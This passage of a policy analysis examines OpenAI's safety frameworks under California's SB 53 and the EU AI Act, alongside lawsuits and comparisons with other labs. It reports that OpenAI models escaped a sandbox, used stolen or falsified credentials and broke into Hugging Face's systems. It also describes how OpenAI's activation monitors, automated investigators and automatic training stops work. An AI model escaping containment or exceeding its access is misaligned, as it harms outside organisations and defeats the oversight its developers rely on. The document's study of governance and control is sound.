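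| November 18 | Safeguards from training to release | Account of current practice |
| November 30 | Limits on superintelligence and checks before each step up | Proposal for shared standards |

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

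OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three further slowdowns:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested model behavior and safeguards in smaller runs.
- It kept a "significant number" of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

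These were real setbacks, but the public record doesn't show how long all of them lasted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after the announcement, so enough work on Astra had continued or resumed to finish the model. The largest run may have started by the autumn, because in November OpenAI asked METR to study misaligned behavior in its "largest reinforcement learning run", though this may not be the run it had put on hold.

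OpenAI also extended its monitoring. The model that escaped had not been monitored this way. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools.

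The system's small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. METR tested the monitoring OpenAI had in July. Its October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, said the monitoring needed improvement.

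OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which is probably too high for a whole training run. If 60 of every 100 units of compute went to inference, monitoring would add 12 units rather than 20. That is still a lot of compute to devote to safety in a competitive industry, which helps explain why OpenAI might want its rivals to take on the same overhead.

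### Asking California to cover training

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their models during training and evaluation. The amendment would fill much of the gap described above, because the duty would apply before staff or customers had access to a model.

One objection is that the requirement would burden smaller rivals. OpenAI had already built a monitoring system when it made the request, while a competitor might have to build one from scratch. Staffing should be a bigger problem than running costs, because the engineers who design the detectors and answer alerts at night cost much the same at a small company as at a large one. Running costs shrink with the size of the run. At OpenAI's rate, a developer that spent $5 million on inference would pay about $1 million for monitoring.

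The seriousness of the objection depends on who would have to comply. A monitoring duty with the same revenue limit as SB 53's other heavy duties would spare start-ups. Lehane likewise wrote, about federal rules, that safety requirements should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. A developer just above the revenue limit would still feel the cost more than OpenAI does. That seems reasonable only if the developer's models can break into other companies' systems, so a capability threshold would make the rule fairer.

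OpenAI also asked for a duty to warn victims. A developer would have to give them prompt written notice if its model, during development or evaluation, got past another organization's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Unlike SB 53's first three incident triggers, this duty would not depend on death, injury or catastrophic damage. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach. But the notice would go to the victim, so the state might still not learn of a breach.

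Lehane said Astra now has to pass an alignment evaluation before it gets wider internal use. This comes close to the review before extensive internal use that SB 53 requires developers to describe. He also said OpenAI was developing a framework, still only a plan in September, for reporting serious misalignment incidents and monitoring frontier models, including in internal use.

### Safety cases for training runs

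A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm outside systems. The developer could support it with tests of the sandbox, the share of staged attacks that its monitors caught, and the time staff took to answer alerts. If somebody found a new way out of the sandbox, the sandbox tests would no longer support the claim, and the run should stop until the developer had replaced that evidence.

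OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes aviation's rigor hard to match.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants to test the argument before a run goes ahead:

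1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. It should keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

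These guidelines are stricter than the PF's release procedure in that the head of safety could stop a training run alone, while the Safety Advisory Group only advises the CEO on a release. The dissenting report is also a good idea, because people who have spent months preparing a run have a strong motive to believe it is safe. But all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the CEO could overrule them. The guidelines do give internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access and let auditors see enough to check the argument.

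In the FGF, OpenAI already promises to write down why a model's risk is acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. A safety case applies much the same idea to training. OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice internally, expected to revise them over the following weeks, and was working on a framework to codify them. In September, the guidelines were therefore more than a proposal, but OpenAI had not promised that every training run would meet them.

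### Safeguards in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. It also reports that, for research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

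A quick stop is most useful when the decision to use it is also quick. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surfaced a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if OpenAI met both targets, about an hour could pass before anyone ordered a stop. The automatic stop avoids this delay for the danger that mattered most in July.

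Outsiders could hold OpenAI to these specific, checkable practices more easily than to the FGF's phrase "in some cases". But describing its current practices doesn't commit OpenAI to continuing them. On December 3, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) again listed monitoring during training and internal deployment among its methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, so the practice had not lapsed by then.

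### A proposal to limit superintelligence

Beyond the company's own safeguards, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards on November 30. *People must remain in control of the future* also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as a call for AI labs to agree on such limits.

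The proposal's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

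That criticism is fair for the first principle, since developers could raise an evolving limit whenever they approached it. The second principle has more substance because, if the thresholds applied during training, a developer would have to make its safety argument before a model became more capable, not just before it went on sale. Much would depend on who set the thresholds and who judged the evidence.

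Downes also notes that OpenAI mentions perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure during training, which makes it attractive for a shared standard. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity alone would therefore be a poor measure of progress during the stage of training that worried OpenAI in August.

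### What has entered the FGF

The FGF OpenAI published in May includes none of these measures, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has added them since. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists only formatting and editorial changes to the FGF's announcement page as of September 10. Because the service tracks that page, it could miss a change to the document itself. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the PF to bring its new safeguards together, but it did not promise to revise the FGF.

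OpenAI commits in the FGF to keeping the document "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" under the two laws. Its rules for unreleased models have changed substantially since May, and at least two are directly relevant to SB 53's provisions on internal use: monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and the alignment evaluation before wider internal deployment. OpenAI could add both to the FGF in a few sentences. It could also replace "in some cases" with the criterion it already uses for monitoring, which covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that is being trained or tested with tools. As long as these rules remain outside the FGF, OpenAI can relax them without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change to the framework.

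## What happens if OpenAI breaks or changes the framework

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes certain false statements. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

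SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition covers a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The law has no such exception for breaking the framework itself, so a developer that sincerely misread its own rules could still face a penalty.

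Most of what OpenAI promises in the FGF happens out of public view, so the Attorney General may depend on employees to report violations. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law and report it to the Attorney General.

### Penalties in California and the EU

| | SB 53 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
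| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Grounds for a penalty | Breaking the framework; missing documents or incident reports; false statements | Breaking the Act's duties; withholding or falsifying information; refusing access to a model; ignoring a request to fix a problem |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
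| Power over the model | None | Can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

(The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently.)

For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $900 million, equal to the maximum California penalties for 900 violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find either one violation or 60 if a developer left out a promised safeguard for 60 days.

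Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. That is probably true of the money alone, but a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and lets the state demand internal documents, which may worry a developer more. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the July breach that he still considered the law strong.

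In Europe, by contrast, the Commission could not fine OpenAI just for breaking a promise in its Safety and Security Framework. It would have to show that OpenAI had broken the AI Act, for example by failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks. OpenAI can use the Code of Practice as evidence that it complies with the Act, but only if it does what the Code requires. Signing the Code may also lead to a smaller fine, because the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code when setting the amount.

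The Commission's power to fine these providers began on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Their duties already applied in July, but OpenAI could contest a fine for anything it did before August.

### Enforcement by December 2026

By early December, there was no public sign that California had sought a penalty under SB 53 or that the Commission had gone beyond questioning OpenAI.

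California sued OpenAI over the July breach and other incidents, but apparently under older laws. The complaint's caption lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16 and wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

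*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the alleged violations, including misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's models, agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials, and the development of very capable models without safeguards to match. The complaint names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It does not name OpenAI OpCo LLC, which is responsible for SB 53 compliance under the FGF, but it leaves room to add defendants.

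Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They don't require him to prove a catastrophic risk or interpret a safety framework, and they let a court order a company to stop a practice. The Unfair Competition Law limits the penalty to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a misleading statement reaches many people, so the total could exceed what SB 53 allows.

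The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" is very close to an SB 53 claim. If Bonta can show that one of those policies is in the FGF, he could probably bring a claim under SB 53 too.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other labs have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

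Private groups can't sue under SB 53, so some have turned to California's Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They ask for a court order rather than damages in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which could be hard for advocacy groups.

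Other states have their own powers. Alabama issued a subpoena over the breach in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California also has some influence over OpenAI from the company's corporate restructuring. In October 2025, Bonta announced company concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

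### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 began in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (PF). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required protections OpenAI had not put in place.

The disputed requirement is for "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", as Nolan (2026) calls them in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions.

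*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that a High cyber rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked this autonomy. It also called the PF's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's system card.

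The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The PF lists these safeguards among the requirements for High cyber capability and doesn't make them depend on autonomy. Long-range autonomy is only a research category in the PF and has no formal threshold, so it would be an odd condition for a firm requirement. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* already described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. According to Gallagher, so did Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

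OpenAI has a better argument based on the rule's purpose. A model that can hack but can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage its developer, and the PF itself warns about models that can do both. The rule may well have been intended for that combination, but the requirement does not include it.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its finding on autonomy is open to doubt. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI rated the new model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it might well have had to add the safeguards.

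How a court would rule is hard to predict. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and similar reasoning could apply to a company that writes its own safety rules. But courts are reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI might also have a narrower defense, because the requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company, not release to customers. This defense would help only if OpenAI's staff were not using the model widely.

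A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would be weaker. Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the PF's standard. Someone who read only the introduction could be misled. But OpenAI disclosed the problem in the same document, and it could invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

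OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the PF before the release. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the explanation in the system card amounted to a change to the framework, OpenAI had until March 7 to publish both. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

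The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over the model followed. California generally allows only a year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the state, so the deadline to bring a case may be in February 2027.

### The doubts return in July

The Hugging Face breach made OpenAI's February defense much harder to repeat. Johnston told Nolan that the models involved "clearly" had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly operated independently for days. OpenAI rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Both conditions were apparently met, so the PF seems to have required the safeguards on either reading.

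Yet OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company could argue that a test is not "internal deployment", or that it had not yet assessed the unreleased model's autonomy. The first argument has some support in the text, but accepting it would leave a large gap in the rule, because the hundreds of agents that took part in the attack could do the same damage during a test as during ordinary work.

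Experts also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which the PF requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the internal model looked Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also leaned toward Critical, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough.

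OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating. It said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. By then, the PF was no longer OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53.

### Which document was binding before May 28?

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from January 1, 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May 28. Its Preparedness Framework almost certainly served as the required framework until then, although OpenAI does not seem to have publicly designated it as such.

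The best evidence is OpenAI's response in February. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and defended its reading of the PF. In Nolan's account, it did not argue that the law didn't cover the PF, which would have been an easy way to end the dispute.

If the PF was not its framework, OpenAI had apparently published none for almost five months, which would itself violate SB 53. The PF defines severe harm as thousands of deaths, while SB 53's threshold is 50, so California might have challenged the PF as incomplete. OpenAI could have defended against that challenge more easily than it could have defended having no framework.

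Adopting the FGF in May did not excuse any earlier violation. If the PF was binding in February, OpenAI's conduct with GPT-5.3-Codex should still be judged by the PF's terms.

### Does the FGF leave less to enforce?

Gallagher, using Anthropic as an example, points out that a company with two frameworks can keep its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and give the state a vaguer document to enforce. The same criticism fits OpenAI, because several of the clearest requirements in its Preparedness Framework became much more general in the Frontier Governance Framework.

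| Subject | PF | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| A model with High cyber capability | Security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
| A model at the highest level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy the model while its risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Efficacy thresholds and a Safeguards Report | A written justification for accepting the risk |

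If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June, the Midas Project could not have pointed to a safeguard that the FGF required and OpenAI lacked. It would have had to argue that OpenAI's mitigations as a whole were not "appropriate", a word that gives the company a lot of discretion.

Writing rules in general terms has some advantages. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. A developer with a general framework can also replace an outdated test without rewriting the framework. These advantages justify leaving test scores out of the FGF, but they don't justify omitting the kinds of safeguard a dangerous model needs.

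OpenAI's best reply is a sentence in the FGF's introduction: "The PF and FGF together describe OpenAI’s practices". If the two form a single framework, the PF's requirements are still enforceable. The FGF supports this reading by referring to Appendix B of the PF for details of deployment governance. OpenAI's system cards also support it, because they rate models by the PF's levels.

The rest of the introduction supports the opposite reading. OpenAI states that under California's law "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework", and does not include the PF. It describes the PF as its "own approach", which covers situations where its practices go beyond legal requirements. A court would probably treat the sentence about both documents as a description of how OpenAI works, not a promise to follow every line of the PF. The case for treating Appendix B as part of the framework is stronger, because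 the FGF refers to it for a subject that SB 53 requires a framework to address.

The PF still has some legal force through the rules on false statements. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the PF while ignoring one of its requirements, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Bonta could also sue over such a statement under the Unfair Competition Law. But he would have to show that OpenAI misled people, which he would not have to do for a violation of the FGF.

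The FGF also makes a few firm statements that the state could test. In its security section, OpenAI writes that "environments are continuously monitored" and that models run in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. OpenAI published this about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later acknowledged that it had not been monitoring the main model's behavior.

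This may be the most promising basis for an SB 53 claim over the breach. OpenAI could reply that the passage concerns the security of its computers and data, not a model's behavior, and that a sandbox can fail without making the description false. Both arguments are reasonable, especially since OpenAI did isolate the test. But the same section lists sandboxing under insider threats, so OpenAI can't easily claim that sandboxing was unrelated to what models might do. The outcome would depend largely on what OpenAI was monitoring in July, which its internal records should show.

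### How OpenAI can change the FGF

OpenAI sets out the process in the last part of the FGF:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or executive leadership proposes an update.
2. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process with other staff, and determines which updates are necessary.
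3. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight".
4. OpenAI publishes a changelog with the changes and its justification for them within 30 days of the update.

The heading mentions an "approval process", but OpenAI doesn't say who approves an update. The two oversight bodies receive material changes, but the text doesn't require their consent. The legal department has the clearest role, which makes sense for a document about legal duties. It is less suited to judging whether a weaker safeguard is safe, so that judgment depends heavily on how closely it works with technical staff.

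The 30-day period matches the one in SB 53. OpenAI could therefore remove a promise on June 1, release a model the next day under the weaker rule, and explain the change on July 1. SB 53 doesn't seem to forbid this, provided the change is genuine and the justification is honest. The Code of Practice gives the AI Office earlier notice, because a signatory must send the office the full updated framework within five business days of approving it.

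Neither the FGF nor SB 53 defines a "material" change. Removing the cyber tiers would clearly qualify, unlike correcting a job title. The phrase "in conjunction with" in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how a developer might present a substantial change as a clarification.

At least every 12 months, OpenAI must also assess whether the FGF is adequate. The 12 months run from the "Effective Dates" of the two sets of rules, so the first assessment for California is due by January 1, 2027. The EU deadline is less clear because OpenAI doesn't define when the Code took effect. If OpenAI means August 2, 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, the first assessment was due in the summer of 2026.

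If an assessment finds that OpenAI is not following the EU Code, the company promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. It makes no equivalent promise for SB 53. It also doesn't commit to publishing the assessments, so the public may see a result only if OpenAI changes the FGF.

### Where the two documents stand

The FGF does not appear to have changed since May. OpenAI may already have good reason to update it, because its models have reached the highest cyber tier and the company has introduced new rules for training.

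The rewrite of the PF that OpenAI announced on August 18 also seems unfinished. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still rating Astra against the PF's existing Critical threshold, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

Because of the delay, OpenAI is releasing Critical models under a policy that lists no safeguards for them. OpenAI has described what it did for Astra, but that announcement doesn't set requirements for later models. One argument for taking time is that the company learned a lot from the breach and might soon need to replace a rushed document. It could publish interim requirements for Critical models while it works on the rest.

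SB 53's rules on changes may not apply to the new PF when it appears. If only the FGF counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, the company can weaken the PF without publishing a justification. Changes to the PF's Appendix B might be an exception, because changing who approves a release would also change the governance that the FGF describes. OpenAI has separately committed to keeping the FGF up to date with its policies, so a substantial rewrite of the PF should also lead to a revision of the FGF.

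### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed frontier AI laws since SB 53. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

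Illinois's law requires independent audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. An auditor could use evidence the public can't see to check, for example, whether OpenAI wrote down its justification for a release or followed its private incident response plan. This would make violations much easier to discover than they are now, when the state depends on subpoenas and whistleblowers.

But audits would not solve the problem of vague commitments. Gallagher warns that a company can easily pass an audit against a weak standard it wrote for itself. An auditor could check whether OpenAI ran its tests before releasing a model, but would struggle to decide whether the remaining risk was "acceptable" because the FGF doesn't define the term.

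OpenAI says it designed the FGF for "various frontier AI laws", but it names only California's and the EU's. The New York and Illinois laws give OpenAI a reason to revise the document, since it lists changes in the law among the grounds for revision.

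## How other developers answer the same two laws

Anthropic split its safety rules into a legal document and a voluntary policy about five months before OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on December 19, introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, as a voluntary policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the California law.

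Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. SB 53 doesn't give developers a choice between signing a code and showing compliance another way.

### Five companies, the same questions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table draws on both for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At least Meta's policy changed in between, since METR does not list loss of control among the risks it covers, while the institute credits Meta with provisions on it.

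| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Two: FGF and PF | Two: FCF and RSP | One listed: Frontier Safety Framework | One listed: Frontier AI Framework | One listed: Risk Management Framework |
| Date | FGF May 2026; PF April 2025 | FCF December 2025; RSP 3.4 July 2026 | September 2025 (version 3.0) | 2025, since extended | 2025 |
| Signed the EU safety chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
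| Risks covered | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | Cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation (FCF) | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Cyber, chemical and biological; later loss of control | Malicious use, including cyber and CBRN; loss of control |
| Thresholds for each risk | For three of four | A tiered system for the FCF's risks | Yes | Based on threat scenarios; a reviewer called them "undisclosed" | Yes, with numbers |
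| Safeguards tied to thresholds | In the PF, not the FGF | In the RSP | Yes, including security levels | Halt development at the top level if the risk cannot be reduced | No procedure links a threshold to a release decision |
| Internal use | "In some cases" | Published analyses of the riskiest internal models (RSP) | Covered | No disclosure of whether outside tests come first | No disclosure of whether outside tests come first |
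| Outside evaluators | "May" give input | Review of some risk reports; yearly check of procedures (RSP) | Outside tests, no formal audit | Outside tests, no audit mechanism | No audit or oversight body |

Developers differ most in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. xAI has numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called them "effectively non-binding" because crossing them has no consequences. The FGF has a similar weakness, and its thresholds aren't numerical.

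Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a plan for each of four thresholds. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, access controls, continual testing for ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. The company may change these details if the overall protection is no weaker.

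Anthropic also has a fairly precise threshold for automated AI research, a risk missing from the FGF's tiers. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. The baseline would be the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, which would normally take two years.

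Anthropic's commitments on internal models are also much more specific than the FGF's "in some cases". Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier in these ways than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

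Under SB 53, California receives only confidential summaries about internal use, so Anthropic's policy gives the public more than the law does. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so a slow assessment would delay publication. The rule's term "internally deployed" may also exclude a model still in training.

Only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how outside testing related to internal use, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That is a poor result for safety, but OpenAI at least disclosed it. Its later alignment test for Astra before wider internal use addresses part of the problem.

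OpenAI is behind two other signatories, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on manipulation. Anthropic did not mention this risk when it announced the FCF, but by July 23, 2026, its Transparency Hub listed manipulation among the risks covered by the FCF's tiers. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it. xAI's position is less clear because its broad category of malicious use might include influence operations. The institute noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation, although Meta has not accepted the code's duty to do so.

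### OpenAI against METR's yardsticks

METR looks for nine elements in a safety policy:

- capability thresholds;
- security for model weights;
- safeguards on release;
- conditions for halting a release;
- conditions for halting development;
- tests that bring out a model's full capabilities;
- a timetable for evaluations;
- accountability;
- a process for updates.

In December 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine elements, and xAI's had six. xAI's policy lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out its models' full capabilities, and a timetable.

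METR assessed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) because the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) did not exist yet. Of the nine elements on METR's list, the FGF lacks one, a condition for halting development. It covers another, full capabilities, only weakly, by treating a test result as a lower bound. The other seven are there in some form. METR's count shows only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague timetable counts as much as a strict one.

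METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a better comparison for judging how detailed a framework is. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the EU code. The November version also draws on SB 53.

| Subject | METR's example | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| Start of risk assessment | When the main training run begins | "May" take place during development |
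| Quick tests | At each doubling of effective compute, after each later stage of training, and before new teams or tools get access | "May from time to time" take place |
| A cyber tier | The model solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | No number |
| Safeguards at that tier | Security against most attackers before development; identity checks on users before release | "Appropriate" mitigations |
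| Access for outside evaluators | The most capable versions, their written reasoning, and versions with minimal safeguards | No terms |

(The cyber tier and its safeguards come from the August version.)

METR's example draft shows that a developer can write specific rules for most of the subjects on which the FGF uses "may". OpenAI does not break the code by falling short of this draft. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the code, and does not recommend it as a way to reduce risk to acceptable levels.

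METR's example also shows how quickly numerical thresholds go out of date. Judging by its browser attack, GPT-6 Astra has very likely passed the eight-hour threshold, so a developer using that threshold would already need a higher tier. This is a reason to update the threshold regularly, and METR's example requires a review of the framework at least once a year.

### Weaker promises to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

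The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

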